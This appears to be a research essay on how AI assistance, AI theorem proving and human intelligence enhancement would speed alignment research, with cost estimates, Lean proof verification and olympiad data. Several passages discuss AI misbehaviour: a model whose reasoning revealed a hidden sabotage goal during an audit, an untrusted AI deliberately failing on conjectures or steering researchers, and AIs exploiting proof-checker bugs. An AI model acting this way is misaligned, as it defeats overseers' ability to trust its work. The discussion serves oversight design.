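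Researchers working without AI would lose most of the speed. The table shows the estimated human work needed to repeat the August study for one failure. The estimates assume two minutes to check a benchmark question, four hours to devise and code a method, and one minute to grade a response. Each benchmark has about 200 questions.

| Task | Hours of human work |
|---|---|
| Inspect five benchmarks by hand | 8 |
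| Devise and code 150 methods | 600 |
| Grade every response on three to five benchmarks | 1,500 to 2,500 |
| Grade only 100 responses per method | 250 |

Grading is the largest item because many of the benchmarks use a language model as the judge. An ordinary program could grade some of them by checking a multiple-choice answer or the result of a calculation. For the others, people could grade a sample of 100 responses per method, which would measure the failure rate to within about 10 percentage points, and fully grade only the few best methods. The whole job would then take roughly 900 hours, or five and a half months for one person. At $150 an hour it would cost about $130,000, while five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000 before grading.

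But people might not need all 150 methods. For two failures, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different places in the ranking with Petri, a tool in which one AI converses with the model and another judges its behavior on a scale from 1 (safe) to 10. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the top method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the middle method did about as well as the top one. They tested only four methods per failure, and agents may have needed many attempts to produce even an average one. But if the pattern is general, a human team that tries 20 methods would get most of the benefit with a fraction of the work.

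Audits would slow down more. Reading 2,100 conversations at five minutes each would take 175 hours, whereas Bowman needed two hours with an AI to sort them. People would also have to conduct the conversations first. An ordinary text search could replace some of the sorting if a model is careless about hiding its sabotage. One model in the blind test wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and a search for "sabotage" would have found that. If a model never used such words, people would have to read much more or accept that they would miss things.

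Researchers would lose the least by working without AI on failures that nobody has learned to measure. As Chen and colleagues point out, agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Someone first has to notice the failure, perhaps in a handful of odd conversations, and work out what those conversations have in common. Agents can speed up the search for a fix only after that.

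## What AI mathematics changes for the theory programs

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If a developer refuses AI help, agent foundations, ARC's work on predicting networks and the theory of debate could therefore lose more than their small need for routine labor suggests.

### The record of 2026

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques had solved other problems. The same month, a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each.

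In September, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can become infinite in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and that a written version ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge published only the 17-million-line version for the proof checker Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says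 that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

AI systems have also solved problems in theoretical computer science, the field closest to the theory of debate. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes a problem they posed in 2015 and gave to various people, none of whom solved it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made only partial progress when the computer scientist tried it. A colleague then prompted the model to first try to show that the problem was NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and it found a proof in about an hour. A second problem by the same computer scientist remained unsolved.

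### Proving, stating and defining

These results mostly involve proving or disproving statements that someone had already made. Mathematicians also have to find statements worth proving, and sometimes they need new definitions before they can state anything useful. Bernhard Riemann did both for his hypothesis in the nineteenth century, and Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a formal version of it.

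People had to prepare even the Erdős problems before AI companies could treat the collection as a benchmark. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each one for a public website. The DeepMind team then limited itself to problems that someone had already written in formal logic.

AI systems can find useful statements in some fields. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a research agent that received broad tasks, such as grouping data in a way that protects privacy and is easy to explain. The agent proposed its own algorithms and theorems. It also found a three-item counterexample to a result in an earlier paper, showing that an existing method did not protect privacy as its designers had claimed.

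The agent worked in an area where researchers agree on what makes a theorem useful. A stronger privacy guarantee or a smaller error is an improvement, and published papers show what people have achieved so far. Alignment theorists have few such standards. One mathematician had Claude and GPT write more than 100 pages of open problems for AI safety, but someone still has to work out which of those problems would help with alignment if solved.

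Definitions are harder still. For example, theorists would like a rule for working out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, which logical induction did not provide. But they haven't agreed on what properties a good rule should have, so they can't yet ask an AI to find one and then check its answer.

It is unclear how far AI systems can get with this kind of work. Thane Ruthenis, an agent foundations researcher, argues that AI mathematics has so far combined known pieces in predictable ways. Ruthenis grants that enough computing power should in principle produce conceptually new work on a well-defined problem, but doubts that this settles the question, because the amount required could be enormous.

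The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a difficult case for this view. Alpöge started from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite systems of numbers. That method counts how many times a polynomial is zero at the same point, and the count has no obvious equivalent for the ordinary integers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the count with a chain of theta lifts, a tool from another part of number theory. The pieces were known, but nobody had seen how to combine them. Still, Claude had a fixed target, which theorists trying to define an agent lack.

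### Which task holds alignment theory back

Judging by its history, the logical induction project would have gone roughly 1.2 times faster with a perfect theorem prover. If an AI had instantly done everything that came after Garrabrant found the criterion, the project would have taken 32 months instead of 38.

That is probably too low, because the search for the criterion also involved proofs. Theorists often reject a definition when they find it has an unwanted consequence, and an AI could find such consequences much faster. If half of the 32 months went into working out the consequences of unsuccessful ideas, the whole project could have taken 16 months, a speedup of about 2.4. Nobody recorded how the time was divided, so half is a guess. The remaining 16 months would still depend on someone having the right idea.

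ARC was in a similar position before it stated the matching sampling principle. Proofs and algorithms are now the main bottleneck in its work on random networks, and a strong AI prover could greatly speed up that work. But ARC can't use a better prover to decide how to define "mechanistic" or what counts as an explanation of a trained network.

Once someone has invented a debate protocol, an AI could look for a proof that it works or for a dishonest strategy that defeats it. A quick counterexample would save researchers months of trying to prove something false.

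So theory can lose a lot without AI even though it involves little coding. A group that refuses AI help gives up least while it is looking for a definition and much more once it has a list of precise conjectures. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, suggested a similar division in mathematics generally, telling the Washington Post (2026) that mathematicians may put more emphasis on research directions, new techniques and definitions, and on judging which ideas matter.

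### How theorists use the models

Alignment theorists' experience so far fits this division. ARC can give its precisely stated problems to AI systems as well as to outside mathematicians, and an AI refuted ARC's stronger conjecture about estimators.

Agent foundations researchers have had less success. Two of them try to give language models some of their work at least once a day. In 2026, they found the models most useful as a better search engine for known facts relevant to a problem. The models could occasionally finish a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and they often wrote useful code. For anything new, they were almost always useless, because they produced text that sounded relevant but made no sense.

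The same researchers were testing newer models at the time, which were better at the tasks that earlier models had done fairly well, but it was too early to judge them on new theory. The report covers only two people's experience, and stronger models have appeared since. It is also hard to separate a model's weakness from the difficulty of explaining a half-formed idea, since a human mathematician who joined the project for a day might not have helped much either.

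### Does AI mathematics favor safety?

Some theorists think AI mathematics could advance AI safety more than AI capabilities. One version of the argument, from May 2026, rests on a forecast of AI with near-superhuman mathematical ability by early 2027 and on the claim that AI was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research. If both are right, there should be a period when people can prove much more about AI systems but the systems themselves are not yet improving as quickly.

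Developers can make a model more capable by trying many changes and keeping whatever works, with little theory to explain why. They can't use trial and error in the same way to align a superintelligence, because one failure might be catastrophic. A proof that a method always works is therefore more useful for safety than for capabilities, especially if alignment turns out to be hard.

One objection is that theory has contributed little to deep learning over the past 20 years, so more of it may not help safety either. Another is that the same theorem can advance both safety and capabilities. A full account of how training shapes a network might help developers avoid giving it dangerous aims, but it might also help them design a faster training method.

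Critics also argue that alignment mainly lacks concepts. They say that hardly any precise mathematical problems have solutions that would help much with the dangers of advanced AI, and that making a vague problem precise often takes most of the effort. On this view, a prover that could settle any stated problem would have few useful problems to solve. A defender of the argument replied that easier proofs would let theorists test definitions much faster, and that some areas are closer to formalization than others. Dividing a neural network into its working parts is closer than predicting what moral views an AI would settle on.

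The prediction about mathematics looks good after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The predicted period of safety is less certain, because AI research is also being automated quickly. In May, almost no organizations could use a large computing budget to produce mathematics useful for safety. If that is still true, much of the period could pass before theorists use it.

The argument is strongest for programs like ARC's, which already have conjectures to work on. If AI development halted, the length of AI's lead in mathematics would also matter less, since theorists could use existing models as provers and take as long as they needed to find better definitions.

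### Correct results that nobody understands

Proofs that people can't follow may also give them an answer without the understanding it was supposed to bring. In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems but object to companies using them as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and teach. An AI may produce the solution without this process.

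Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that understanding is the real value of mathematics, but argues that people's idea of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians may learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

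The computer scientist with the NP-hardness problem experienced both on a small scale. The AI's proof took more than seven pages, and even a specialist in the area could not see the intuition behind it. The computer scientist decided that finding a new proof would be easier, and eventually wrote a two-page proof that established slightly more. Knowing the correct answer in advance helped. An AI proof can thus lead to understanding, but in this case someone had to spend a lot of time on a problem that was already solved.

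How much it matters for alignment that people can't understand a proof depends on what the theorem is for. If a theorem guarantees that a certain training method keeps the chance of a catastrophe below one in a billion, and all its assumptions hold for the real system, developers could rely on it even if nobody understood the proof. In agent foundations, theorists usually want a proof to help them learn why a definition works so that they can improve it, and a proof they can't follow is much less useful for that.

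No alignment theory yet offers a guarantee like the one about training. Most theorems in the field are, for now, steps toward better concepts, so the medalists' concern applies fairly strongly to them.

### A checked proof from an untrusted AI

People can let an AI write a proof and then check every step with ordinary software. This still counts as AI assistance, but they don't have to trust the AI's honesty to know that the theorem is true.

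It works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with a single multiplication, but finding those two factors takes a search. Lean breaks a proof into tiny steps, each of which has to follow a fixed logical rule. A small program called the *kernel* checks the steps, and the check doesn't depend on why anyone chose them.

The procedure has five steps:

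1. People write the definitions and the theorem in Lean and keep them in a separate file.
2. The AI writes a proof, however long or obscure.
3. People compile the proof on an isolated computer, because AI-written code could in principle do something else, such as delete files. They then export the proof as a plain record of logical steps.
4. Several independent checkers go through the record and reject it if any step breaks a rule.
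5. A comparison program confirms that the AI has proved exactly the theorem in the people's file, with no changes to the definitions.

Mathematicians followed this procedure for the Riemann hypothesis. Within a day of the code's release, dozens of people had compiled it, and all got the same exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it. Two comparison programs confirmed that the theorem proved was the one stated in Mathlib. People could therefore be confident in the result before anyone, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

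### What people still have to trust

The checkers can't verify that a theorem means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the resulting statement as well-formed, even though it is false.

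People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose theorists define a "safe agent" by a list of conditions, two of which contradict each other. No agent can meet the definition, so every claim about all safe agents is vacuously true. An AI could prove that safe agents never deceive anyone, and every checker would correctly accept the proof.

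People also have to check that the code proves the result they are interested in. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Torres describes another case, in which three researchers showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not match the written proof. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it is not evidence that the written argument is correct.

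Checking the definitions can take a lot of work. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and experts had already examined Mathlib's version. By contrast, an AI from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. In November, Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions. At one minute per line, reading them all would take about 93 hours. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to formalize mathematics but warns that doing it badly and in haste could cause lasting damage.

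Alignment theorists would have to check that a formal definition of honesty or harm matches an idea that people have never made precise, whereas mathematicians already have a precise definition of a finite simple group. They would also have to check the assumptions that connect the theorem to a real system. For example, a proof about debates with a perfectly consistent judge can't be relied on when the judge gets tired and becomes inconsistent.

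Finally, the checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that powerful AI models found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. Developers responded with more independent checkers, since a false proof is unlikely to fool them all. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, which is much safer than assuming that an AI is honest.

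### Choosing what to prove

An untrustworthy AI could still mislead people by withholding proofs. Suppose theorists give it ten conjectures and it returns checked proofs of six. They may conclude that the other four are false or too hard, and abandon them. If the AI had deliberately failed on those four, proof checkers would not reveal it, because there would be no proof to check. Theorists could ask for a checked counterexample before giving up on a conjecture, but the AI could withhold that too. They would then have to decide for themselves whether the conjecture was worth more time.

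The same problem arises if people let an AI suggest the conjectures. The AI could propose only true theorems with valid proofs and still lead researchers away from the questions that matter. Checking the proofs can't reveal this, because it establishes only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Theorists would need to understand the subject well enough to notice what was missing.

A theory group that refused even checked proofs from AI would lose the most on long formal projects. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) estimates that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which has about 500,000 lines. An Anthropic model produced 13 million lines in 11 days for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that this proof followed a published account from 1995, so the model was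 mostly translating known mathematics. At the Kepler rate, people would need 520 work-years to write that many lines. AI-written proofs are often longer than necessary, and researchers shortened a different one by 60 percent. With the same reduction, the Fermat proof would still take people about 200 work-years.

Alignment theory has produced nothing on that scale. The exact proofs about natural latents take only a few lines on paper. If the formal version of a debate theorem needed 5,000 lines, one person could write it in about ten weeks at the Kepler rate. Unaided theorists can spend that long on their most important results, but not on every conjecture they would like to try. This is a serious loss for ARC, which has a long list of conjectures. But even with unlimited checked proofs about random networks, ARC would still not know what an explanation of its 432-parameter model should look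 like.

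## What more intelligent researchers would add

Even with a perfect theorem prover, alignment theorists would still have to find the right definitions. Hiring more researchers wouldn't help much either, because leading researchers rarely speed one another up. Some theorists therefore propose making researchers more intelligent.

### The proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments would first shut down frontier AI development. Biologists would then look for ways to raise human intelligence, and many enhanced researchers would work on alignment for years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They believe that alignment has a solution but that today's researchers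 are nowhere near it.

They give Einstein's general relativity as an example of what such people might do more often. He worked it out from a few observations and a great deal of thought, long before discrepancies in satellite clocks would have made its effects obvious.

The plan depends on the halt, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced people to win a six-year race to build an aligned superintelligence before companies build an unaligned one. They consider enhancement the most promising of several options, but are very unsure it would work. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that even without solving alignment, smarter people might design better treaties, or speed up medicine and science so much that there would be less reason to rush AI.

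### Problems that allow one attempt

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who coauthored the logical induction paper and now works on enhancement, makes a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written under the name tsvibt (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). The argument starts from the observation that doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards.

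Like the theorists who think AI mathematics favors safety, Benson-Tilsen argues that trial and error can make an AI more powerful but can't align a superintelligence, because the first failure would kill everyone. People would have to work out alignment by thinking, so Benson-Tilsen concludes that a greater capacity for new ideas would help them more with aligning AI than with building it.

This argument depends on the claim that alignment allows only one attempt. Developers already make many attempts on models whose failures are safe, and they learn something from each. If those lessons apply to superintelligence, much of alignment is ordinary trial and error, and labor matters more than the argument suggests. Yudkowsky doubts that they apply, and also doubts that anyone at the present human level of intelligence could solve the problem on paper. He leaves the choice of method to the enhanced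 researchers.

One objection is that many of the additional smart people would go to work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is a real drawback, but replies that more intelligent researchers would more easily see the danger in what they were building, and that developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large group of people who were obviously more able. Both replies are guesses about how people would behave, and Benson-Tilsen admits that very smart people can deceive themselves. The objection matters less during an enforced halt, but it would apply again once the halt ended.

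### Is this the same as asking an AI?

Critics say the plan resembles OpenAI's, because both involve creating something more intelligent than today's researchers and leaving alignment to it. They consider the biological version worse, because developers can inspect, restrict and switch off an AI in ways that nobody would accept for a person.

Defenders of human enhancement answer that an enhanced person would probably have ordinary human motives, since their brain structure and emotions would be much the same as everyone else's. The difficulty is making them intelligent enough. An AI researcher may soon be intelligent enough, but developers don't know what its goals are, and a language model can produce kind and helpful text by a process that has nothing to do with caring about people.

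The critics reply that nobody should feel comfortable with people of IQ 300 who still have a normal desire for status. Yudkowsky and Soares take the risk of a power grab seriously, but think it is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives.

The defenders have the better argument when enhancement is modest, since people have long experience of living with geniuses and judging their character. That experience becomes less relevant as enhancement goes further, so the motives of the people who might contribute the most would also be the hardest to predict.

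### Olympiad scores and later research

Nobody has produced an enhanced researcher, so the evidence comes from naturally occurring differences in ability. The best data for theoretical work come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students solve six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) covers all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and records their later doctorates, publications, citations and honors in mathematics. Because it includes every contestant, it can show how many equally able people achieved little, which studies that start with famous scientists can't do.

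The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants from the same country and year and calculated how later success changed with each additional point. The table applies their results to a ten-point difference.

| Later outcome | All contestants | Predicted for ten more points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 32% |
| Publications in mathematics | | about 30% more |
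| Citations | | about 50% more |
| Invited to speak at the field's main congress | 1% | 2% |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Contestants who scored ten points higher had moderately higher ordinary output, but they were twice as likely to be invited to the congress and more than twice as likely to win a Fields Medal. Agarwal and Gaule found the same pattern when they compared contestants with other mathematicians. An olympiad gold medalist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate of a top-ten mathematics department. They suggest that talent may matter even more for exceptional research than for routine work.

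The factor of 50 does not mean that a gold medalist produces 50 times as much important mathematics. Only about nine people in the whole sample won the Fields Medal. At most four mathematicians receive it every four years, so a small lead over the competition can decide who wins.

It is also unclear how well the scores measure the ability that alignment needs. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and contestants have only a few hours to find them. Mathematicians also have to form concepts and hypotheses, as Agarwal and Gaulé point out, and the contest doesn't test this. The scores reflect practice as well as innate ability. A medal might also help someone's career by itself, although *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier draft, gives evidence that the correlation reflects underlying talent.

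Circumstances also made a large difference. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Both gaps are about as large as a 13-point difference in score would predict.

### Fifty years of gifted children

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. He gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a college entrance exam for students four or five years older, because ordinary school tests were too easy to distinguish very able children from exceptionally able ones. Researchers have since followed more than 5,000 participants into adulthood.

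David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who took over the study, describe its first decades in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*. Thirty percent of the children who scored at least 500 in mathematics or verbal reasoning (the top 1 in 200) went on to earn a doctorate, as did 50 percent of those who scored at least 700 (the top 1 in 10,000). The national rate was about 1 percent.

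Stanley's team had recruited these groups in different years, so researchers also compared people within each group. Within the top 1 percent, the top quarter earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter, and more often had tenure at a leading university. Better access to education can't be the whole explanation. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports that, among 1,586 participants, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication than others with the same highest degree.

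*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) concludes that there is no threshold above which ability stops mattering. Some psychologists had argued that there was one, often put at an IQ of about 120. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed a wider range of research and also found little consistent evidence for a threshold.

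However, the overall relationship between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science is weak. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation was 0.19. Most of the studies in it relied on self-reported achievements, and they left out gifted samples.

A weak correlation can still matter a lot for rare achievements. Suppose ability and achievement both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.19. People three standard deviations above the mean in ability would average only 0.57 standard deviations above the mean in achievement. But their chance of being in the top 1 in 740 for achievement would be about 1 in 150, or about five times the usual chance. This would help explain why olympiad scores make more difference to medals than to number of publications.

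High ability guarantees very little for any one person. Of 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability, 44 percent had a doctorate by middle age, 15 percent had a patent, and 7.5 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university. If 1,000 enhanced children had similar careers, about 75 would get tenure at such universities, spread across all academic subjects. Very few might work on alignment unless someone persuaded them that it was worth doing.

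Interest and training matter as well as ability. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on a test as children with 586 graduate students from leading departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s, the two groups were about equally successful in their careers, but 26.6 percent of the graduate students had patents, compared with 14.5 percent of the others. Among those who had qualified through their mathematics score, the figure was 19 percent. The graduate students had already chosen science and won places in the best departments, whereas the others were selected only for their test scores.

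Tests can also measure the wrong thing. In 1921, the psychologist Lewis Terman began to follow a group of children with high IQs (Clynes, 2016, *How to raise a genius*). The group produced few distinguished scientists, and Terman had rejected two boys who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, whose IQ of 129 was too low. Stanley suspected that a test of mathematical reasoning would have found them both.

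Later researchers found that spatial ability matters too. Of 563 participants who took spatial tests as teenagers, 160 had a patent or a scholarly publication by age 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5 percent of the variation in the kind of work they had produced, and their spatial scores explained another 7.5 percent. Nobody has done similar research on the abilities that help people find new concepts for alignment. A program that raised IQ scores might therefore produce excellent engineers or lawyers but few people who could define an agent.

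### Losing scientists and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the value of scientists with that of their buildings and equipment. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities in the 1930s, and bombing during the Second World War later destroyed university buildings. Neither event was a response to how well a department was doing, so Waldinger could use them to estimate how each kind of loss affected research.

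Losing 10 percent of its scientific staff reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and still affected it in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Losing the most eminent scientists was particularly damaging.

These results fit the idea that exceptional people are hard to replace, but they don't isolate the effect of intelligence, because the dismissed scientists also took their experience and professional contacts with them. The research is also about losing good scientists, and adding better ones may not have an equal and opposite effect. Much of science now depends on expensive equipment, and a modern alignment team without computing power would lose far more than a 1940s mathematics department with a damaged building.

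### Beyond the observed range

The most able participants in the research on gifted children had estimated IQs of about 160 or more. IQ ranks people on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is usually 15. If scores followed a bell curve all the way up to 200, only about one person in 80 billion would score that high, and about 8 billion people are alive. Researchers therefore have no group of such people to study, and no way to check that a test measures the right thing at that level.

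An Olympiad contestant with a perfect score of 42 would be expected to produce about twice as many publications as one with the average score of 16, and receive three times as many citations. If the trend continued for another 26 points beyond a perfect score, we would expect about four times as many publications and nine times as many citations as for the average contestant. But the benefit might level off, or it might suddenly increase if some problems are accessible only to people above a certain level. We can't tell which would happen from the finding that there is no threshold below 1 in 10,000.

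An enhanced person might also differ from someone born with the same ability. Biologists would choose genetic variants for their average effect on test scores in the general population. Nobody knows whether those effects would still add up in one person with hundreds of the variants, or what else the variants would change. Breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, which shows that selection can change a trait greatly, but the chickens have poor health. Breeders may just not have cared enough about health to protect it. Improving a brain may also be harder than increasing body weight.

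Estimates of what is feasible come mostly from people working on enhancement. One developer of gene-editing methods argued in 2025 that existing data were good enough to produce people with IQs from the high 100s to the low 200s, and that the technology could be ready in five to eight years. The main obstacle was turning an edited stem cell into an embryo, and one promising project needed $4 million for tests on primates. In theory, the variants already found in people add up to an IQ of about 1,700, but the developer expects gains to stop long before that because of physical limits such as the size of the birth canal. The children would then have to grow up and train. Among olympiad contestants who earned a doctorate in mathematics, 90 percent did so within 13 years of their last contest, or by their early 30s at the latest. On this schedule, the first enhanced researchers would finish their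 training around 2060. Some might be faster, like Joseph Bates, the boy who inspired Stanley's study and had a master's degree by 17. Editing adults' brains would avoid most of the wait, but no one has made a comparable estimate of how much it could achieve.

The gains are therefore speculative, and the delay is fairly certain. One critic who accepts that dramatic enhancement is possible still can't see how a ban on AI could stop reckless developers from building AGI for longer than ten or twenty years. If so, embryo enhancement would come too late.

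Alignment has also drawn on few of the exceptionally able people already alive. About 800,000 people are in the top 1 in 10,000, but by one guess only 10 to 20 people had developed an original approach to alignment by early 2024. Many able people never get the chance to do research. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but supplied 64 percent of the olympiad's gold medalists. Education also helps. According to Clynes, gifted children who skipped a grade were 60 percent more likely to earn a doctorate or patent than similar children who didn't. During the first decades of a halt, finding and training such people would be the only way to get more exceptional researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that even the best of them are not good enough, but testing that would require recruiting many more.

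### Which programs would gain most

If the enhancement works and the new researchers want to study alignment, a rough estimate of their effect could treat the threefold difference in citations between an average and a perfect olympiad score as a threefold difference in thinking speed. By the speedup formula, a program that is 80 percent thinking would then run 2.1 times as fast, while one that is 80 percent routine labor would run only 1.15 times as fast. This estimate leaves out the two most important possibilities, that a better idea makes experiments unnecessary and that ordinary people would never have had the idea.

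The table ranks the main kinds of work with those possibilities in mind.

| Work | Expected gain | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing definitions in agent foundations | Largest | Analogy with exceptional mathematics |
| What counts as an explanation of a trained network | Largest | Analogy with exceptional mathematics |
| Proofs about random networks and debate | Large to moderate | Data on olympiad contestants |
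| Better ways to divide a network into parts | Moderate | Analogy, and the history of the methods |
| Fixes for failures that researchers can measure | Moderate to small | One experiment, and estimates of working time |
| Labeling, grading, reading transcripts and running trials | Least | Estimates of working time |

The evidence is strongest for the middle of the table, because an olympiad contestant and a theorist with a precise conjecture both have to find a proof of a definite statement. The case for the two rows above also depends on better problem solvers being better at finding the right problem to solve. This is plausible, because Fields Medals often reward new ideas as well as proofs, but Agarwal and Gaule didn't test it separately.

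The history of logical induction gives some idea of how much agent foundations would gain from faster thinking. Finding the criterion took 32 of the project's 38 months. If the researchers had found it three times as fast and the other work had still taken six months, the project would have taken about 17 months. Enhancement would matter much more for problems on which nobody is making progress, such as working out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. If finding the answer is like winning a Fields Medal, 20 people of gold-medal ability have as good a chance as 1,000 graduates of the best departments. This is only an analogy, and it assumes the factor of 50 is accurate.

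A small group of enhanced researchers might be enough. Many twentieth-century physicists who could not have invented quantum mechanics did useful work with it once others had. If a few enhanced theorists found the right definition of a goal or a shared concept, ordinary mathematicians could do much of the work that followed, and enhancing hundreds more people might add little.

The same reasoning applies to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) unsolved question of how to explain a trained network. The 432-parameter model that ARC failed to understand is a good test, because any team could try it without much computing power or staff. If exceptionally able people who had never worked on it made quick progress, that would be direct evidence that ability is the bottleneck. ARC could run a version of this test today by inviting former olympiad medalists, without waiting for enhanced researchers.

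ARC's conjectures about random networks and the mathematics of debate would probably benefit too. But ordinary mathematicians can already share this work, so having more of them during a halt could achieve some of the same gain. Inventing a debate protocol with a weaker stability assumption is closer to finding a definition, and might benefit more. Trials with human judges would benefit very little. They need many participants, and if enhanced people were the judges, the results wouldn't show whether anyone else could judge a debate reliably.

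Interpretability researchers have to alternate between ideas and experiments. A more intelligent team might have saved months by foreseeing that random strengths were too weak a test of a network's parts. It would still have had to wait a week or two for each training run, so better judgment about which runs to do would help more than faster thinking between runs. This conclusion rests on analogy, since nobody has compared how many experiments more and less able interpretability researchers need.

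Work on training fixes could be shortened in the same way. By the earlier estimate, people would need about 900 hours to develop and test 150 methods for one failure without AI. If a more able team could get equally far with 50 methods, it would need only about 330 hours, even if it coded and graded no faster. But it might not get that far with so few, since Anthropic's researchers were already very able and their intuition was still a poor guide in the experiment with a weak teacher and a strong student. If such results are hard for anyone to predict, higher intelligence will help less.

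Noticing failures that no benchmark covers takes much less labor than searching for fixes, so more intelligent researchers may add more there. No data exist on this, because nobody has recorded who notices new failures first or how long it takes them.

More intelligent researchers would add the least to work that is slow because of its volume. A hundred enhanced researchers working at twice the normal speed would still need seven years to label the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary. They would do more good by looking for a way to divide up a network that doesn't require so many labels.

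## Where enhanced researchers would still stall

Some obstacles to alignment research have little to do with researchers' ability or numbers. Nobody, however intelligent, can safely find out whether a superintelligence is aligned by releasing it and watching what happens. Researchers also have to judge their own solutions, answer questions about values that no experiment can settle, obtain models and computing power, and find people willing to act on their results. Greater ability might ease each of these difficulties, but it is much less likely to remove them.

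### No safe test

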